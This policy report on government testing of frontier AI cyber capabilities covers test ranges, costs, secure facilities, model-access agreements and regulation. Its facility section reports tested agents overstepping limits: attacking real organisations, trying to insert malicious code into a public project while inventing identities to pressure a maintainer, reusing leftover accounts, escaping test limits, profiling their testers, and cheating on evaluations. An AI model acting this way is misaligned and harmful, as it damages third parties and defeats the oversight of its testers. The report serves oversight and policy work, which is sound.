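A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attack and defence. AISI first used public puzzles in which the player hunts for a hidden piece of data. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. So AISI began building its own ranges, with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

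The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Experts spent five months on it and expected it to last as a test for some time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, which had been small and weakly defended. Its builders also planted no way in, so a model had to find a weakness they didn't know about.

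Two OpenAI models succeeded the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Faisal reports.

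Several conditions limit how far this result applies to a real company. AISI had OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so public users of the same models would face obstacles that the testers did not. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. These conditions don't explain the gap between the models, though. In April only one model had completed The Last Ones, and by December two models could get through a hardened network for less than the price of a day's consultancy.

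### What a programme of range tests costs

Testing 10 models on 12 ranges, with 10 runs per model on each range, would take 1,200 runs. At $168 per run, the total would be $201,600.

The figure is rough. A total depends on the average cost of a run, which a few very long runs can push well above the median. Models that fail may cost more than those that succeed, because they can keep running until they reach the limit. The $168 is also based on one model's prices on one range.

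A model that fails all ten runs could also have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 5%, the testers would need 59 straight failures, which at $168 a run would cost about $9,900 for one model on one range. It makes sense to spend that much only on models that seem close to succeeding.

Building the ranges costs much more than running models on them. IFP assumes that a post costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, if four people spent five months on each range, one range would cost about $580,000 and twelve about $7 million. Many ranges would be simpler than Zero Energy, and a government body can buy some of them. The American security firm SpecterOps helped AISI design and build ranges, and it advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones, in *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A government should ask who else has bought a scenario,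 because if a developer trains its models on the same one, their scores will be a poor measure of how they handle an unfamiliar network.

A range, whether bought or built, can quickly stop being useful for testing models, as Zero Energy did for OpenAI's best models in its first test. The team therefore has to start on the next range before it needs one.

This programme would cost $202,000, less than 4% of the computing money in IFP's larger budget for the American centre. But a longer range that would take a person a week might need 5 billion tokens per run, or $5,000 at $1 per million tokens. The same 1,200 runs would then cost $6 million, more than IFP's whole allowance for computing.

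### What a secure facility must provide

The first requirement for a secure test facility is isolation. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach when it runs code, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives other testers free tools for building one. Sandboxes can have flaws, so people outside the testing team should control a separate barrier around the whole test network. Agents often need to download software during a test. The facility can keep its own copies of the usual packages, which removes the most common reason for connecting to the internet.

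In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, advice for organisations that test a model's cyber capabilities or switch off its safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool and permission, issuing passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

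The facility must also protect the companies' secrets, including the existence of an unreleased model, its weaknesses and the keys that give access to it. Staff testing one company's model should not be able to open another company's files. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, links kinds of access to the security risks they bring and is a useful starting point for deciding how much protection each test needs.

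An agent under test can learn more about its testers than it should. In April, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. An agent able to send messages out could have passed this on. File names, user names and old project notes should therefore stay off test machines.

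Classified work needs a separate network, approved premises and cleared staff. Closed models are hard to use for this work because a secret question sent to a company's ordinary servers leaves the government's control. The developer would have to install the model inside a classified system. Open-weight models are easier to use because officials can copy them onto a secure machine and keep it disconnected from everything else. A body that does little secret work should borrow a room and a network from an intelligence or defence agency.

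Logs must record every instruction, every action, all outgoing traffic and any change staff make to the settings. If a developer has agreed to keep no record of the tests, the government's log is the only one. Someone also has to examine the logs, because a score alone won't reveal cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. No team can read thousands of long runs, so software has to pick out the suspicious passages for people to check.

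A director can ask for a demonstration of each requirement before the first dangerous test:

| Requirement | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Isolation | A test machine tries to reach a forbidden outside address and fails |
| Company secrets | A tester working on one company's model can't open another's files |
| Classified work | Security officers confirm that no cable or wireless link leaves the secure network |
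| Logging | Staff reconstruct a randomly chosen run, including its outgoing traffic |
| Shutdown | The person on duty stops every run, at night, against the clock |

The demonstrations need repeating when a stronger model arrives. AISI has built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, and has used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

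### When tested agents act on the outside world

AISI's own facility fell short in July 2026, when staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided.

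Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did 43 runs with Mythos 5, so the model misbehaved in about one in five. That rate isn't a reliable guide to other settings. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and in several runs the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

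AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as in its earlier cyber tests, so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had also had the developers' filters switched off and had not told the agents what they must not do online. It acknowledged that it had once judged this risk acceptable and had not reassessed it quickly enough as models improved.

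Other testers lost control in different ways. OpenAI's agents got past the limits of their test before attacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed cases in which a misconfiguration had connected its test machines to the internet. An outer barrier that the testing team can't open by itself would guard against all of these failures.

Strict isolation may make a model look weaker than it is, because real attackers use the internet. AISI therefore builds fine-grained controls into its ranges and requires a justification each time an agent goes online. A simulated internet inside the barrier would be safer still, but building it and keeping it realistic takes work.

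Supervising tests matters as much as containing them. The unsanctioned activity began on a Saturday, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on the Tuesday morning. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. Live monitoring of the tests might have let them stop the agents on the first day, so a body without weekend staff shouldn't leave its most dangerous tests running over a weekend.

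One named official should approve each high-risk test, including the model, its network access and the stopping conditions. The approval should lapse when a stronger model replaces the one tested, because newer models may not behave better. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and could resume most of the work. The interruption lasted about two months, long enough for a company to release a new model. A government with a single test site should decide in advance which tests can't be delayed that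 long, and arrange for an ally or another agency to run them.

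## Getting access to models and company information

Testers can examine a closed model only as far as its developer lets them. "Access" can mean an ordinary customer account, or permission to work on the model's parameters inside the company. A government needs to know which kind it has before it relies on the test results.

### Levels of access

Each kind of access in this table answers a question that the one above it can't.

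| Access | Question it adds |
|---|---|
| Public use | What can an ordinary customer do with the model now? |
| Early version | What will customers be able to do, while the company can still fix it? |
| Safeguards removed | What could the model do for someone who got past the safeguards? |
| Full written reasoning | How did the model reach its answer, and did it cheat or hold back? |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | What could a thief do with the model after training it further? |
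| Internal documents | What has the company found, and what is it running that it has not released? |
| Staff | Why did the company decide as it did, and does it follow its own rules? |

Governments can use publicly available models without negotiating access, though a company may suspend an account that is repeatedly used to request help with hacking. Early access is more useful if testers get the version that customers will use. Companies often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a good result on an early version can be out of date by the time the model is released.

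The case for removing safeguards is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose testers send a model 100 requests for help with a cyberattack. It refuses 95 of them, and three of its five answers work, so its score is 3%. With the safeguards off, it answers all 100 and 60 of the answers work. If refusals fall equally on easy and hard requests, then:

attacker's success rate = model's ability × share of requests that get past the safeguards

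If a model without safeguards succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time, and its safeguards let 5% of requests through, an attacker succeeds 3% of the time. If someone then publishes a trick that gets half of all requests through, the attacker's success rate rises to 30% without any change to the model. Testers who had only the safeguarded version would not have foreseen this. They need both versions, because testing with the safeguards off doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

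Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text can reveal that the model recognised a test, or that it found the answer online instead of working it out. But even the full text is an incomplete record of what the model computes, so there can be problems that don't appear in it.

Testers who have a model's weights can train it further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, and can study its internal activity directly. Companies guard the weights more closely than almost anything else they own. As a workable compromise, testers can run their experiments on the company's machines, so the weights never leave.

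Documents and staff can provide evidence about a company that testing its public models would not reveal. For example, its most capable model may be one that only employees use. Engineers can also reveal that nobody follows a written safety procedure, provided they can talk without a manager in the room.

A government can also get these kinds of access in a different order. A regulator may have thousands of pages of documents but never have run the model, and a testing institute that knows the model well may know nothing about how the company protects it.

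### What the voluntary agreements promise

The American centre has announced agreements with five companies, but none with Meta. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026.

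When the centre announced the 2024 agreements, NIST said they built on President Biden's executive order on AI. The agreements remained in place after the change of president, but on different terms.

The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. NIST reports that developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

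The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed in 2023 to let the British government see their models early. The UK AI Security Institute reports that it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. The institute also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. The British government signed broader memorandums, mostly about the economic uses of AI, with Anthropic and OpenAI the same year.

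NIST's May announcement doesn't specify a minimum length for a test, who may publish the results, or what happens if a company refuses. In practice, AISI publishes some results and shares others privately with the company and officials.

Companies have so far faced few consequences for refusing to let governments test their models. According to National Technology News' *MPs say government must ‘fundamentally change’ the way it thinks about AI*, the Commons science committee was concerned in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models. The committee wanted the government to name any developer that refused, and considered such a refusal a breach of the agreement reached at the Bletchley Park summit. Naming a company is easy for the government, but it works only if customers or investors care.

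### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the federal government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes.

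The order works through security agencies more than through the Commerce Department's centre. A letter from Senator Ted Budd (2026) describes the arrangement. The treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could hand over a model and not learn what the testers found.

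Developers planning a launch may now have to deal with two sets of government testers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised them to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days.

Thirty days is tight for a thorough test. The earlier budgeting example had three people working on one danger for six weeks, or 18 person-weeks. Fitting that work into 30 days would take between four and five people, and some tasks won't go faster with more staff. Thirty days is also the maximum, and a company that offers only three days still counts as taking part.

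Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form", and events that summer suggest it was less voluntary in practice. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models. Officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since a company with federal contracts may treat a request much like an order.

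### Seventeen days without early access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

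The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

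Seventeen days is more than half of a 30-day test period, so a company could have launched a model in that time with little or no British testing. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company withheld a model by choice or because its government told it to. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

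### The September accord

On 29 September, while the British restriction was still in place, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message as "police yourselves".

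Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can check what a testing institute rarely sees, such as whether staff follow the company's security rules. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and a promise to hire one doesn't by itself give any government's testers access to a model. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A government that relies on the accord should ask whether its own technical staff will see the auditors' reports.

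At the end of 2026, American officials have agreements with five developers, an invitation to all of them, and considerable informal influence. AISI has regained its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill and the White House's tolerance.

### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to compel what AISI and the American centre have to request. The AI Office exercises these powers in stages:

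1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the maker of a general-purpose model.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access through the company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
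4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is large enough that the company's board would need to decide whether to refuse.

The office has started with the first stage. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, it sent model makers its first formal questions, headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that makers of models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the most serious large-scale dangers, had to answer additional questions about their duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific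 adviser to support testing. As far as is publicly known, it has not yet fined a company or forced one to hand over a model.

Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If all 36 only ran tests, working 44 weeks a year and spending 18 person-weeks on each danger in each model, they could complete 88 tests a year, enough to test 22 models for four dangers each. The true number is much lower because some of them will be managing, answering lawyers or preparing evidence that meets a court's standards.

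It is less clear how early the office can act. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the European market, so a company could contest a demand for access to an unreleased model. The law is strongest for models that Europeans can already use, which are the ones testers least need legal help to access.

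The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July showed another gap. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act already required makers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but in July the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to. It is also debatable whether the duty covers agents still being tested.

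### California and New York

Two American states require companies to disclose information but do not give officials the right to test models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

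These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size.

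New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Governments elsewhere can read the published plans and assessments for free, and should do so before they negotiate, so that they don't ask a company for what it has already disclosed. But the company writes the summary, and officials can't repeat the tests it describes.

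### Britain's missing power

Britain has neither kind of law. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as the second of its ten gaps. It treated independent verification of companies' claims and safety evidence before release as separate problems. If a law gave AISI access to every model, AISI would still have to find the dangers itself, whereas a duty to provide evidence would require companies to show that they had looked for them.

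The committee also observed that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain, and it would have to decide whether AISI or a separate regulator should have the power to require that access. But a company could respond by launching in Britain later, or not at all.

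### Voluntary or compulsory access

The best argument for voluntary access is how much testing it has produced. The American centre has completed more than 40 evaluations without a statute, while the EU, which has far stronger powers, has so far only sent questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because its powers began two years after the centre's first agreements. Still, developers gave the centre models with the safeguards removed, which they might not have volunteered to a regulator.

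Depending on a company's goodwill may also make testers cautious. A team that expects to need the company's next model in three months has a reason to soften its report on this one, or to leave out an awkward question. Outsiders can't easily measure this because they don't see the questions testers decide not to ask. AISI has published unflattering results about models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence against the effect, but those results don't show what, if anything, AISI left out.

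A legal power to compel access would protect a tester from a company that stops cooperating. It is less certain that it would have helped in September's dispute. If British law had required access, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that they had no choice, which might have been enough to defeat an informal request. But the administration could have responded with a binding order, and the companies would probably have obeyed it because they keep their staff and servers in the United States. The companies could also have postponed their British launches until the American review was over.

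Market size therefore matters a great deal. Few developers would give up the whole EU market to avoid an evaluation. A country of five million people has much less bargaining power, and the only effect of a demanding access law might be that its citizens get new models later than their neighbours.

Legal powers can coexist with a cooperative relationship, though. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in Europe, describes the AI Office's approach in the year before enforcement as very cooperative, even though everyone knew the fines were coming. This is only weak support for combining legal powers with cooperation, because he is one adviser describing a period before any fines.

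On balance, a country with a large market should keep voluntary agreements for routine testing and add a narrow legal power to require access when those agreements fail. The power should cover only the most capable models, set a minimum test period and protect trade secrets. A small country will get more from a well-written agreement, or from an ally's tests, than from a law it can't enforce.

### What an access agreement should contain

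The periods below are opening positions for a negotiation.

| Term | What to write |
|---|---|
| Models covered | All models above a stated level of capability, including those that only the company's staff use |
| Notice | The company gives 60 days' warning of a planned release |
| Test period | Six weeks, counted from the day the testers' accounts work |
| Version | The company lists every change made after the test, and the testers may repeat it |
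| Depth | Versions with and without safeguards, full reasoning, and work on the weights for agreed studies |
| Capacity | A daily token limit high enough for the longest tests |
| Company information | The company's own test results and known incidents, and an engineer who answers questions within a day |
| Confidentiality | The company keeps no record of the testers' questions; the testers protect its secrets |
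| Publication | The company has ten working days to correct errors and flag secrets, but can't veto the conclusions |
| Urgent danger | The testers may warn ministers and security agencies immediately |
| Refusal or delay | The company gives a written reason within two days and states whether another government asked for it |
| Ending | Three months' notice, and no withdrawal during a test |

Companies will probably resist the publication and refusal terms most. If a government has to concede something, it should accept a longer delay before publication rather than a veto, because a late report is still useful. It should keep the right to warn ministers. The refusal clause would have helped in September, when British officials needed to know quickly whether they were dealing with two companies or with the White House.

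A minimum test period does little good if the company can meet it by giving testers a different version from the one it sells. Testers should ask for digital fingerprints of both the model they test and the model that goes on sale. If the two don't match, the company has to explain what it changed.

### Signs that access is failing

Shrinking test periods are the clearest warning that a company is restricting the government's access. Suppose a company allows 30 days to test one model, 20 for the next and eight for the third. Neither cut looks like a refusal, and the company may plausibly blame each on a launch date. The director should record the number of working days allowed for every model and compare it with the time the company gives its own testers. If the company's staff also had only eight days, the problem is a rushed release, but if they had two months, the company is restricting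 the government's access.

Access can also get worse while the test period stays the same length. The company might deliver the version without safeguards only two days before the deadline, or provide summaries instead of the model's full reasoning. Accounts might stop working for a week with no extension to the test. Staff may also start to drop questions because they expect the company to object, and a director will find this out only by asking them.

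Another bad sign is a company advertising that the government tested its model when the testers are not free to publish their findings. Customers will take the test as an endorsement, so the agreement should let the testers correct that impression publicly.

A legislature can monitor the body's access without seeing secrets. Each year, it can ask how many frontier models companies released, how many the body tested before release, the median number of days it had to test them, and how often it received a version without safeguards. If a minister won't provide these numbers, members should assume that access is getting worse.

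## Turning test results into warnings and decisions

Access lets a government get test results, but those results protect people only if someone with authority acts on them. There are eight steps between choosing a danger to study and changing a decision, and different people control different steps.

| Step | Who should decide | What commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risk | Director, after asking officials what they have to decide | Staff study what is interesting or easy to measure |
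| Build the test | Team leader, with specialists in the danger | The test resembles an exam more than an attack |
| Run it | Team leader, within approved limits | Weak tools or small token limits make the model look harmless |
| Check for errors | Someone outside the team | Nobody reads the transcripts |
| Tell the developer | Director | The company hears too late, or fixes only the example it saw |
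| Brief officials | A policy lead who knows their timetable | The briefing arrives after the decision, or loses its caveats |
| Publish | Director, after consulting security agencies | The report helps attackers, or describes a model nobody uses any more |
| Change a decision | The minister or official with the power | Acting on the finding is nobody's job |

IFP's plan for the American centre assigns few staff to testing general abilities, as an independent check, because companies already do that well. The other staff would work on questions that need the government's own data and expertise. Officials should supply most of the questions, but they can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, so a director could reserve a fifth of the team's time for subjects the researchers choose.

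The person who checks a result should not have built the test. AISI has released Transect, free software that helps a checker follow an agent's work and compare the testers' interpretation with the transcript. Testers also use AI models to mark other models' answers, and a faulty marker can spoil thousands of results without anyone noticing. AISI has published a statistical method for measuring how reliable these markers are.

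The routine in software security is to report a flaw privately to the developer, allow time for a fix, and then publish. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC explored how far this could work for AI safeguards. It doesn't transfer perfectly, because a model trained to refuse one trick may still fail against a variation. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate "universal" jailbreaks, tricks that work on many kinds of request, against the best-defended systems. After a fix, testers should try new tricks before they consider the flaw closed.

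The American system seems weakest at briefing policymakers. According to IFP, briefings are infrequent because too few experts are available, and they tend to be high-level and sanitised. Speed is a problem in Britain too. Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond.

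### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI tested the model's hacking ability and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it considered the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already advancing quickly.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles in which the player hunts for hidden data, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber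 Tasks No AI Could Solve*.

Three successes in ten attempts is a rough measurement, because at the 95% confidence level the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished the same network in six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence of progress.

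AISI cautioned that the test networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that the model started with access to them. It concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. Many organisations have systems like these, though a well-run bank would not.

IFP reports that in the days after the release, the White House hurriedly set up an interagency task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. IFP says the US government had been warned for over a year that AI was approaching this threshold.

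IFP, which was campaigning for a bigger budget for the American centre, blames the lack of an expert team with the mandate, access and skill to answer officials' questions. But money alone would not have given the infrastructure agency access to Mythos. Somebody had to decide in advance which agencies would need access to a dangerous new model on the first day, and arrange it with the company.

A one-page brief would have helped the officials who had to act that week. One based on AISI's results might have looked like this:

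| Part of the brief | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model took over a small simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, without human help |
| Comparison | It completed about two-thirds of the steps on average; the next-best model completed half |
| Not known | Whether it would succeed against active defenders |
| Confidence | High that it is better than earlier models; low on the exact success rate |
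| Decisions needed | Which agencies should have the model to check their own systems, and whether to tell hospitals and utilities to patch faster |
| Deadline | Before the company widens access |

British officials had more notice. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and its sister model Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said this access helped to identify risks in advance, but Anthropic itself took the main step to reduce them by restricting the model and starting a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

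Sceptics thought the alarm was overdone because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch caused no catastrophe, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the warning, since defenders who took it seriously had time to patch their systems. Without a catastrophe, it is also hard to prove that the warning was needed.

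### Tracking change over time

A single test shows officials what one model can do today. To plan, they need to know how fast models are improving, so AISI also tracks results over time. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations.

AISI's best-known series tracks the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete on their own, measured by how many hours the tasks would take a skilled human. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear in May whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

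The revision matters a great deal to anyone planning defences. If a task length doubles every *d* months:

growth in a year = 2^(12/*d*)

The last column below shows how long models would take to go from two-hour tasks to tasks that fill a 40-hour week, about 4.3 doublings in task length.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From 2 hours to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 35 months |
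| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 22 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 20 months |

If the faster trend continued, a department that planned on the November figure would have lost more than a year of preparation time by February. The trend may not continue, and the result also depends on how many tokens testers allow.

When old tasks become too easy and testers replace them, a change in a series like this may come from the new tasks rather than the models. Testers can guard against this by running several older models on each new set of tasks. They should also keep their old estimates public. AISI's critics can tell that its eight-month figure was too slow only because AISI published it.

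The trend becomes more useful when officials agree in advance what they will do at each level. For example, the NCSC could decide now to change its advice to hospitals when a model reliably completes attacks that take an expert two working days. Officials could then use the trend to estimate roughly when the change will come, and they wouldn't have to argue about the threshold during an emergency.

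### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the use of AI to build more capable AI, a danger that no single test can measure. They said AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Burnham read these passages to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

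The directors believe, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence" these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

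AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, reports that AI agents were already writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems were proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Progress could slow down or speed up, and the main worry is that faster development would leave too little time to measure new abilities and build safeguards.

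Most of the evidence on this subject is inside the companies, so AISI had to give a judgement where it would normally report a score. A prime minister needs that kind of judgement, but it is harder to check afterwards. The directors helped by stating their uncertainty, and Burnham read that statement out. Little of the uncertainty remained in the headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

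Burnham used his appearance before the committee to announce four principles, which he wants other countries to accept:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Governments and the public know about the risks. Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the labs.
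4. **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI helps science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Prime Minister also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Britain then takes over the group's presidency and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027.

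The letter was probably only part of the reason for the decision that followed so quickly. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and on the Saturday before the letter he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He told MPs that comments from various quarters had already been pointing towards a change in the government's posture. The technical body's letter still seems to have been useful, because it gave him authority and a date for a step he was preparing to take.

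Burnham ordered the reviews of government cyber defences at the same time, but in response to an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that ministers suspected involved AI tools. He said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the increase could come from better detection.

So far the principles bind no company. They call for incidents to be reported "quickly" but, unlike California's law, set no deadline. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry had themselves told him intervention was needed. One test of whether the principles have had any effect will be whether an outside expert can publish such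 evidence unredacted in a year's time.

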